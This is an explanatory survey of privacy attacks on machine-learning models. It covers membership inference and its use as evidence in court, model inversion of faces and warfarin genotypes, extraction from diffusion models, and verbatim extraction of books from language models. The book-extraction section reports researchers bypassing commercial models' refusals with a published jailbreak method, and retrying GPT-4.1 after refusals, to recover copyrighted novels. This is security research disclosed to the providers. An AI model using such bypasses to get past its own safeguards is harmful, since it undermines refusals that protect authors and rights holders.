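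Results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models and tracked nearly 17 million texts across them. When a text was in the training data, the attack estimated a 54% probability, on average, that it was. The estimate for a single text typically varied by about 14 percentage points between models, so the attack classified many texts differently depending on the random order of the training data. Texts were easier to identify if they were long, contained unusual words, or appeared late in training.

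The researchers found no correlation between how easily a text could be identified as training data and how easily it could be extracted. They took the 1,000 top-ranked texts and calculated how likely the model was to continue the first 50 tokens of each with the correct next 50. For the most exposed training text, the chance was about 1 in 100,000, and an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts to be 90% sure of getting the passage once. A text can shift a model's probabilities enough to be detected by comparison with 128 other models, even though the model remains extremely unlikely to reproduce it.

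These results also reopened the argument over LiRA and RMIA. RMIA did better with four reference models (an AUC of 0.643 versus 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 versus 0.658). Tao and Shokri reply that this version of RMIA differed from the published one, and that the gap with many reference models is within random variation. Neither attack reached an AUC of 0.7, so which one is better matters little to an author who wants to know whether a particular book was in the training data.

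The largest of these models is far smaller than current commercial models, so the experiments can't establish how much a frontier model memorizes, especially of passages that appear on thousands of pages. But they suggest that an outsider with no reference models should expect to do worse than LiRA did under these conditions.

### Where attacks do better

Several features of fine-tuning help an attacker. The dataset is small, the developer often trains on it more than once, and the original model may be public. A public original is a natural reference model, because the attacker can use it to measure how predictable each text was before fine-tuning.

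*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack, EZ-MIA, based on this comparison. It focuses on tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. In a discharge summary, any medical model will predict "pressure" after "blood", so a correct guess there reveals little. But if the original model gives the patient's surname a probability of 0.01% and the fine-tuned model gives it 2%, something in the fine-tuning data has made the name 200 times as likely, even though it still isn't the top guess. The attacker doesn't train anything and runs the text only once through each model, but needs the probability of every token.

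Tao and Shokri tested their attack on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on AG News, a set of news articles, and ai4privacy, a set of texts containing invented personal details. The attacker had one reference model.

| Fine-tuning data | Passes | AUC, InfoRMIA | Members found at 1% false positives, InfoRMIA | Members found at 1% false positives, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 0.843 | 23.0% | 3.6% |
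| AG News | 4 | 0.945 | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| ai4privacy | 1 | 0.644 | 10.6% | 3.8% |
| ai4privacy | 4 | 0.822 | 27.2% | 10.4% |

InfoRMIA, using four reference models, found 12% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% after one training pass over AG News. If 1% of candidates were members, a little over half of the texts it flagged would be members. This is far better than any result against the pre-trained models, although the model attacked here, GPT-2, is old and small. AUC can also mislead. Three more passes over AG News raised the AUC but lowered the share of members that InfoRMIA found. Hayes and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on the same texts twice. The AUC rose, but the attack did worse at very low false-positive rates.

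Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee success, however. The attack by Nemecek and colleagues on Llemr did only slightly better than guessing.

A high membership score also doesn't mean that the model has memorised the sensitive part of a text. On ai4privacy, Tao and Shokri found that two of the ten texts with the highest scores contained no personal details. The personal details scored slightly lower, on average, than the words around them. On AG News, however, people's names were more than twice as likely as ordinary words to be among the top 1% of tokens. Checking the names and diagnoses directly would be more useful to the hospital than relying on one score for each record.

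Another way to get a stronger signal is to test many texts together, which researchers call dataset inference. Someone who owns a whole archive only needs to know whether the developer used the collection, not which articles it used. For example, an attack with an AUC of 0.55 is nearly useless on a single text. If its scores are roughly normal, members average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than non-members. Comparing 100 suspect articles with 100 known non-members would produce a difference that chance could match about one time in ten. With 1,000 of each, that falls to about once in 30,000, provided the texts are independent.

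The calculation assumes that the two sets are alike in every other respect. If the non-members are slightly newer or less polished, averaging over 1,000 articles magnifies that difference as effectively as it magnifies the effect of membership. Testing whole documents doesn't avoid the problem. Hayes and colleagues criticise several studies for using the training cutoff to decide which texts were members, including *Did the Neurons Read Your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which tested whole books and papers.

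Retrieval databases are an easier target because the attack doesn't depend on the model having memorised anything. Many assistants search a set of documents while answering and add the closest matches to the model's input. If an answer contains a detail found only in one document, that can be enough to reveal that the document is in the database. This is a weakness in the system around the model, so access controls on the documents matter more than how the model was trained.

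### Membership inference as evidence in court

Authors, artists and news publishers have sued AI developers for training on their work, in cases such as *New York Times v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference attacks can't provide evidence for such claims, however good the attacks become, because nobody can measure how often they would wrongly indicate that a developer had trained on a work.

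The false-positive rate in such a case is the share of models that the test would still flag if the developer had removed the disputed article from the same data and trained the model again many times. Those models don't exist, so the claimant would have to train them to measure the rate. That would take the rest of the training data, the training procedure, and the money to train large models repeatedly, all of which researchers have in a laboratory.

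Claimants have to substitute something else, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each substitute researchers have proposed. The most common is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, usually because they are newer. Apart from the problem with dates, the test's error rate on those texts can differ from its error rate on the article. Suppose a model that never saw the article has a 50% chance, due to luck in training, of giving it a very low loss, but always gives the other texts a high one. A test that flags a text as training data whenever the loss is low would wrongly flag the article half the time, yet its error rate on the other texts would be zero.

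Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in dates. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers from the month on either side of the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and simple classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart. But this method doesn't test older work, and the developer may have collected the papers long before the official cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data. Stated cutoffs also aren't always accurate, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is from after its official cutoff.

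Maini and colleagues, in their work on dataset inference, suggest a substitute: comparing a published text with drafts that the author never released. If the model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, it presumably trained on it. One objection is that final versions are usually better written than drafts. A more serious one is that other people write about a text once it is published, and the model may have trained on what they wrote. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name from a list and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but on none of the books, would still predict "Harry Potter" far more readily than "Leo Osborne". Measuring the test's false-positive rate would require training a model on text from a world in which everybody had written about Leo Osborne instead.

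The same reasoning weakens some evidence that claimants have already used. Some authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* describes another defence a developer could use when an auditor presents results to a judge or jury. Attacks tend to flag records similar to the training examples as well as the examples themselves, so the developer can show the court similar records that the attack also flags but that were never in the data. The paper concludes that attacks can identify a memorised group, but can't reliably show which of its members the developer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also examines the dispute from the developer's side, and treats it as a separate problem from privacy auditing. An auditor working for the developer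 can train models with and without a record and count the errors. The hospital could run this test for any patient, but a patient who suspected the hospital couldn't run it themselves.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string planted in the text before publication. A newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article's code, where no reader will see it. Later it computes the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and checks where the real one ranks. If the model never saw the number, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of landing in the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 10 million would give a false-positive rate of 1%. The newspaper doesn't have to retrain anything or know what else was in the data, but it must choose the number at random, and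 nobody else may copy it.

This guarantee covers only false accusations. The test can still miss a page that was used, because a model trained on the page only once may not retain the number, and a developer may strip hidden text from web pages before training. Canaries also can't help an author whose books are already in circulation.

A watermark works in a similar way but runs through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software generating the text chooses green ones slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text also produces green tokens more often. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about 9 green tokens contains 28, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion. They cite work that detected training on watermarked text when as little as 5% of the training data was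 watermarked. However, the method requires a language model to write or rephrase the text, and few novelists would accept that.

The third kind is verbatim reproduction, which claimants in several of the lawsuits have relied on. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, unpredictable passage word for word, coincidence is an implausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming the continuations are about equally likely. Someone who tried 1,000 prompts, each with a billion plausible continuations, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Nobody can count plausible continuations exactly, but for two or three sentences of original prose the number is enormous. Counting from 1 to 100 or repeating a string from the prompt would not be evidence of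 training on a text, because that output is predictable.

Even a long match doesn't always identify the source. Other sites quote and copy news articles, so a model could have learned the passage without its developer visiting the newspaper's own site. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between reproducing a text and having it in the training set. For most authors, though, getting any match is the bigger obstacle. None of the texts that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified as training data could realistically be extracted, so a model's failure to reproduce a work is poor evidence that its developer didn't use it.

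## How can private images be reconstructed from a vision model?

The first model inversion attack recovered genetic data rather than faces. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) attacked a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin. The drug prevents blood clots, but too little risks a stroke and too much risks uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another, partly because of variants in two genes, so the model takes the patient's genotype as an input, along with details such as age, height, weight and race.

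An attacker who knows the patient's dose and some of the other details can use the model to infer the patient's genetic variants. One of the genes, VKORC1, has three possible combinations of variants. The attacker tries each combination and checks how close the predicted dose is to the real dose. They also give more weight to combinations that are common in the population, using frequencies that medical studies often report. If other details are missing too, the attacker adds up the weights over all their possible values.

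The attack predicted the genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for guesses based on population figures alone. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype would have been only about 5 percentage points more accurate. The attack was only about 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of what it revealed came from the real link between genes and dose, which any useful dosing model has to contain, so it also worked on people whose records were not used to train the model.

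### Searching for a face

Trying every possibility doesn't work for photographs. Even a small black-and-white portrait can have 10,304 pixels, each with any value between 0 and 1. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used the model's confidence scores to guide a search instead. The attacker knows the name of someone the model can recognise, and looks for the image x with the lowest cost:

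cost(x) = 1 − f(x) + a(x)

Here f(x) is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image shows the named person, so 1 − f(x) shrinks as that confidence rises. The term a(x) accounts for anything else the attacker knows, for instance from a blurred photograph of the person, and is zero if the attacker has only the name.

The search starts from a black image. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, or how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. The search ends after 5,000 steps, or sooner if it stops making progress.

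The researchers trained three small networks on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They showed each reconstruction to paid online workers beside real photographs of five people, one of each, and asked which person it depicted, if any. For the simplest network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% of the time when the target was among the five. Guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. The target's photograph in the line-up had not been in the training data, so the workers could not identify the person by matching a training image.

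The other two networks had hidden layers, which process the pixels before the network outputs a name. Their reconstructions were blurrier and the workers did worse, though still at least twice as well as they would have by guessing.

### Searching among realistic faces

The pixel search fails on deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three face recognisers trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and it failed for every person they targeted. The search found images that the recognisers assigned to the right person, but they looked like meaningless patterns. A deep network will confidently match a great many images that look nothing like a face to a person, and the search usually ends at one of those.

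Zhang and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to realistic faces, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. The attacker trains both on public photographs of other people. After that, most latent vectors produce a plausible face, and the attacker can adjust the vector instead of the pixels. The best vector z is the one that minimises

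−D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z))

G(z) is the generated face and D is the discriminator's score for how real it looks, so the first term penalises unrealistic faces. C is the probability the target model gives to the named person, so the second term is the same −log p loss used in training. λ is the weight on the second term, set to 100 in these experiments. The researchers ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the face with the lowest second term.

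They trained a separate classifier on the same people to test the reconstructions. It recognised 28% to 46% of them, depending on the target model. As a control, they generated faces from the public photographs alone, without using the target model. These also looked realistic, but the classifier recognised none of them, so whatever it recognised in the reconstructions must have come from the target model.

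Most attacks of this kind needed a generator trained on images very similar to the target's, and some needed a new one for every target. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, showed that an attacker can download a ready-made face generator and use it against many models. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker generates faces from 2,000 random latent vectors, crops them to resemble the target's training images, and keeps the 200 that the target most confidently assigns to the named person.
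2. They adjust each of the 200 vectors by gradient descent, cropping the face slightly differently at every step. An image that fools the model only in one exact position does badly under this treatment.
3. To guide the adjustment, they replace the usual loss with one that doesn't fade as the model becomes confident.
4. They test each finished face with 100 more random crops and keep the 50 with the highest average confidence.

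Step 3 deals with a weakness of the −log p loss. Its gradient with respect to the named person's logit has size 1 − p, so by the time the model is 99% confident, the push is down to 1% of its maximum. The search then stalls on a face that still has most of the features it started with. Struppek and colleagues use the Poincaré distance instead:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² ÷ [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)])

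Here u is the target's logits, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is the ideal output, with 0.9999 for the named person and 0 for everyone else. The double bars mean a vector's length. As the length of u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so even small differences from the ideal output produce a large distance and a useful gradient.

The distortion test used in the final selection comes from label-only membership inference. Against one face recogniser, the full attack scored 94%, compared with 76% when it used the usual loss and 80% without the final selection. Against a different recogniser, with generators trained on the same public portraits, it scored 88% and the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 13%. Producing 200 candidate faces for one person took about five minutes on a single graphics processor.

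The Plug and Play attack is still a standard test. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses it alongside IF-GMI, a later attack that adjusts the generator's internal values as well as the latent vector.

### When the attacker can only send queries

Both of these generator-based attacks are white-box, because the attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient. Someone who has obtained the face-unlocking model from a phone would have those parameters, but an ordinary customer of a recognition service would not.

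If the service returns confidence scores, a customer can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and measuring how the score changes. When Fredrikson and colleagues tried this with their 2015 attack, reconstruction from the simplest network took about a minute and produced images that looked identical to the white-box ones. For the two larger networks, each step would have taken about 20,000 queries. At about 70 milliseconds per query, that is 24 minutes per step, and a single face would have taken 50 to 80 days. Searching a generator's latent space takes far fewer queries, because a latent vector contains far fewer numbers than an image has pixels.

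Another black-box method, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, works without gradients from the target model. The attacker sends the service many public images, records the scores it returns, and trains a second network to reconstruct the images from their scores. Given the scores that a particular person's photo would produce, this network generates a matching face.

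An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has made the model more or less confident, but can still check whether similar faces get the same name. An attack called BREP-MI uses these checks to move the latent vector away from the model's decision boundary, on the theory that a face deep inside a person's region is a better likeness than one near the edge. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports that BREP-MI scored 81% against a recogniser trained on celebrity faces. An attacker who has first stolen a copy of the model, as Wang and Luan describe, can use the copy's gradients instead.

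### Does the picture show the right person?

Nearly all the success rates above measure how often a second classifier recognises the reconstruction. That classifier was trained on the same photographs as the model under attack, to tell the same people apart, so Ho and colleagues suspected that the same images could fool both.

To check, they gave the evaluation classifier from one Plug and Play experiment failed reconstructions that looked nothing like the target. It accepted 89% of them as the right person, compared with 0.9% of photographs of random strangers. A classifier with a quite different architecture still accepted 74% of the failed reconstructions. The search had therefore found images with features that classifiers label as a particular person when a human would not, and these features carried over from one classifier to another.

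Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google that had not been trained for the recognition task. They showed Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The table gives some of the results, and its second column describes the images used to train the generator. PLGMI is another generator-based attack.

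| Attack | Public images | People in the target model | Usual score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | Portraits from a photo-sharing site | 530 actors and actresses | 91% | 28% |
| IF-GMI | Portraits from a photo-sharing site | 530 actors and actresses | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI | Faces in works of art | 530 actors and actresses | 73% | 2% |
| PLGMI | Portraits from a photo-sharing site | 1,000 celebrities | 89% | 48% |
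| PLGMI | Other people from the same celebrity collection | 1,000 celebrities | 99% | 74% |

No set-up reached 80% when scored with Gemini, although several had scored well over 90% on the usual test. The label-only attack's score fell less than most, from 81% to 73%.

Using Gemini to judge reconstructions in place of another model is an improvement only if Gemini is more reliable. On real photographs, Gemini recognised 94% of matching faces and wrongly matched 4% of different ones. Reconstructions are harder to judge, so Ho and colleagues also showed 300 of them to four people each and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. When most reconstructions fail, as they do with Plug and Play, errors like these would make the success rate measured with Gemini too high.

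It is less clear how often the usual classifier accepts failed reconstructions. It accepted 44% of those that people judged to be failures. When Gemini was the judge, the figure for the main set-ups ranged from 41% to 99%, mostly towards the upper end. The human comparison may have covered a different mix of attacks. People also disagreed about more than a quarter of the 300 images, which suggests that there is often no clear answer to whether a blurry synthetic face shows a particular person. Still, by either measure, the classifier accepts far too many failures.

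The usual test can also make the wrong defence look best. When the developer of one face recogniser fine-tunes only its later layers on the private photographs, Plug and Play's score falls from 85% to 34% on the usual test, but only from 29% to 25% on Gemini's. Removing some of the network's skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers, looks less effective on the usual test (43%) but more effective on Gemini's (19%).

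Even a successful reconstruction is only a likeness of the person in the training images. The generator that Struppek and colleagues used draws backgrounds that the cropped training images don't contain, so it probably couldn't reproduce them exactly. The target model also needs to learn only enough about a face to distinguish it from the others. If a beard and heavy glasses are enough to identify someone in the training set, the model may contain little information about the shape of their nose, and the generator will supply a plausible nose.

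An attacker trying to identify a stranger can't tell which reconstructed features are real, so a convincing picture of the wrong face could be worse than no picture. Struppek and colleagues show three very different faces that a model assigned to the same person with almost complete confidence. Selecting for robustness removed those three, but the researchers acknowledge that their attack still produces some misleading features.

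### What makes a classifier vulnerable

The most important condition is that each class represents one person. If the hospital instead sold a model that sorts chest X-rays by disease, inverting the class "pneumonia" would produce something like a typical pneumonia X-ray, which reveals little about any one patient. Zhang and colleagues attacked a network like this with seven classes and scored 71%, compared with 14% for the pixel search, but these scores measure how well the images represented a disease.

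Vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text, don't have a fixed list of classes. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, adapted model inversion to them in what they describe as the first systematic study. The attacker searches for an image that makes a chosen answer likely, either one token at a time or across the whole answer. Some tokens depend heavily on the image, while others are mostly predictable from the words before them and so give little information about what the image should look like. Their strongest contribution is a method that gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the image. They report that publicly released vision-language models are vulnerable. The method uses gradients, so it is a danger for models whose parameters are public. The results don't show that a customer could do the same through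 a chat window.

The attacker also needs public images, and their similarity to the private ones matters more than their number. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the public set from 1,000 people to 100, the usual score fell by no more than 7 percentage points. It fell by more than 20 points when they switched to a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, though aligning and cropping the faces recovered much of the loss. The re-scored results suggest that a poor match is even more damaging. With a generator trained on faces in works of art, Gemini classified almost none of IF-GMI's images as the right person.

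The attack works much better when the attacker has a partial photograph. Zhang and colleagues hid the centre of each face, including the eyes and nose, and used the attack to fill it in. The usual score rose to between 78% and 82%. Filling the gap using public images alone scored 34%, so the target model doesn't account for all of that score.

Better training weakens membership inference but may make inversion easier. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their definition of success, a model that uses sensitive features more effectively to make predictions is at least as vulnerable to inversion as one that uses them less effectively. A face recogniser links faces to names, and inversion uses that link in reverse. In their experiments, the attack generally worked better against models trained on more images per person or with dropout, a common measure against overfitting.

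Differential privacy has a similar limitation because it restricts the influence of single records, not what a model learns about a class. Zhang and colleagues found face recognition too difficult to train usefully under differential privacy, so they tested the defense on handwritten digits. The attack still beat the control at an epsilon of 0.1, a very strict setting. On the warfarin model, an epsilon of 1 or less did prevent the recovery of genotypes. But the noise also made the dosing worse, and in simulated clinical trials the risk of death rose to as much as 1.26 times that of patients on the standard fixed dose.

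### Near-copies from image generators

Image generators can leak their training images. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the prompt appears. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a black-box attack that recovered close copies of training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then the largest and most popular open diffusion model.

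The attack starts from captions in the public training data. It targets images that appear there many times, because these are orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised. The researchers generated pictures from the captions and used a form of membership inference to pick out likely copies. Generating several pictures from the same caption helps because a memorised image recurs, while newly composed images vary. Finding the duplicates was also difficult, because comparing every pair of the 160 million training images would have taken about 13 quadrillion comparisons.

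*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion images used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion are near-duplicates. It also reports that earlier work found heavy duplication necessary but not sufficient for memorisation. A private photograph that appears once in the training data is therefore much less likely to be extracted than a film poster copied onto thousands of pages. The same paper found that popular models could reproduce some memorised images after a single step of removing noise, instead of the usual many. The researchers also extracted images from Midjourney, a commercial service whose parameters are not public.

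Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. *MemBench* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates, still reproduced training images, though less often. Given particular prompts, Stable Diffusion also generated copies of shirts and a rug that were on sale at the time. These models are relatively early, and how much a newer generator memorises will depend on its training data and how its developer cleaned it.

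The evidence is also harder to check for closed models. Anyone can search Stable Diffusion's public training data for the original of a suspicious output. If a service keeps its data secret, a partial substitute is a reverse image search of the web, which *MemBench* used to find its originals.

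## What can be reconstructed from a language model's outputs?

An attacker can try to recover passages from a language model's training data, a prompt that somebody else gave the model, or the text behind an embedding. Researchers have recovered a few whole novels almost word for word, but the same methods recover little or nothing from most books. Attempts to recover a hidden prompt usually produce a paraphrase. Embeddings are a more direct target because the attacker can check each guess against the original embedding.

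### What counts as extraction

In verbatim extraction, a model's output matches a passage from its training data word for word. To measure how much text a model could reproduce, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (the suffix). They call this discoverable extraction. Li and colleagues used a similar test on Me-LLaMA, with a match of 30 tokens. In the standard version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each passage counts as either extractable or not.

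Most services pick each token partly at random, so the same prefix can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Probabilistic extraction measures how often it would appear. If the suffix consists of tokens t₁ to t₅₀, its probability is

p = p(t₁ | prefix) × p(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × p(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁ … t₄₉)

and an attacker needs about 1/p attempts to see it once. Because the probabilities multiply, the model has to be very confident about nearly every token. At 90% per token, a 50-token suffix appears about once in 200 attempts, and a 100-token suffix about once in 38,000.

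*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if p, the probability that the model generates it, is at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token. The most exposed training text that Hayes and colleagues found had a p of about 1 in 100,000, far below this threshold. Researchers who have the model's parameters can calculate p by running the text through the model once, without generating anything. A customer in a chat window would have to keep generating answers, and after 1,000 attempts would not know which one was the real passage. But 1/p, the average number of attempts needed, can overstate the difficulty. Cooper and colleagues report that a different way of choosing tokens often recovers passages near the threshold almost word for word in a single attempt.

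Early attacks recovered whatever training data the model happened to output. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, published by Nicholas Carlini and others in 2021, showed that extraction can be reduced to membership inference, as Wang and Luan note. The attacker generates a large amount of output and uses a membership test to pick out likely copies, as in the later attack on Stable Diffusion.

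In 2023, Milad Nasr and others extracted training text from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They didn't know what was in its training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of likely training text. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe this as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT. The attack showed that a commercial model could leak training text, but not whether it would leak a particular author's or patient's text.

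### Books in open models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, they moved the 100-token window forward 10 characters at a time and calculated p at every position. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose p is above the chosen threshold.

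Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that memorised more than almost any other model tested, had memorised less than 2% of most of the 200 books. But it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average hides this variation: the same model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%.

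The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the case against Meta. Each column gives the share of the book in passages with at least that probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
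| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A book can be in a model's training data without being memorised. All three models were trained on Books3, but Kadrey would have a hard time showing that any of them contains his novel. J.K. Rowling, however, could show that 43% of her novel lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces at least half the time.

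These figures describe 50-token pieces, and extracting the whole book this way would require already having about half of it to use as prefixes. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its first few words. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time, and once the opening had dropped out of the context, it had only its own output to continue from. They chose the tokens with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading and let it continue.

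The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so anyone with the same set-up should get the same text. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books. This extraction also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

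### Books in commercial services

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the text the models returned. They tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and if the model continued it roughly correctly, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

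The copies were less exact than the one from Llama, so the researchers needed a way to count near-matches without counting coincidences. They found every stretch of words that appeared in the same order in the book and the output. They joined stretches separated by one or two words and discarded any under 20 words. Then they joined the remaining stretches across gaps of up to 10 words and discarded any under 100 words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. It misses passages that the model produced out of order, so it probably undercounts the copied text.

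Here are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of asking each model to continue:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

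Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it until the researchers bypassed their safeguards with a published, automated method.

*Harry Potter* was one of the worst cases. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most combinations of model and book gave 10% or less. For one of the thirteen books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, extraction failed at the first step with every model. A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

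The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each one to get the most text out of it, and mostly report the single best run. For Gemini, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of *Harry Potter* it produced. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted it with the first sentence of each later chapter, and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the books. GPT-4.1's low score therefore partly reflects its refusals and understates how much it had memorised.

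The researchers notified all four providers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but the method still worked on some of the other systems. Newer models may behave differently. The study also tested only thirteen books, mostly chosen because Llama had memorised them, so it can't show how common the problem is.

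Cooper and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book than extracting it from a model, but whether a model can reproduce a book matters in court. When Ahmed and colleagues were writing, judges had decided two American cases, and both rulings noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. OpenAI has appealed.

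### Why some passages stick

Repetition seems to be the main reason language models memorise text, as it is for image generators. The clearest evidence comes from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Most models had memorised little of it, yet the seven largest that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts. Both parts contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Repetition would also explain why models memorise so much more of popular novels than of obscure ones. For the hospital, the most likely equivalents are standard wording, which is harmless, and passages that staff copy from one note to the next, which can be harmful, as when a patient history is copied into twenty notes.

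Larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the 8-billion-parameter version had memorised only parts of it. The pattern is less reliable for individual books. In the table above, the small Pythia model does slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim* in the last column, although both figures are tiny.

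Memorisation also depends on how the developer trained the model. Among Llama models of similar size, each new generation had memorised more than the last. With the standard 50-token prefix, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 6% for a model of about the same size from Alibaba and 4% for one from DeepSeek. *The Alchemist* was one of the books picked at random, so heavy memorisation isn't confined to titles that researchers expected to be memorised.

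Giving the model more of the original text helps it recall the rest. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. The gains shrink as prefixes get longer, and some passages never became extractable. Tests with short prefixes can therefore badly understate what a model has memorised. But an attacker must already have the longer prefix. A relative, an insurer or a former hospital employee might have two pages of somebody's medical notes, but a stranger probably doesn't.

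### When a convincing output is only a guess

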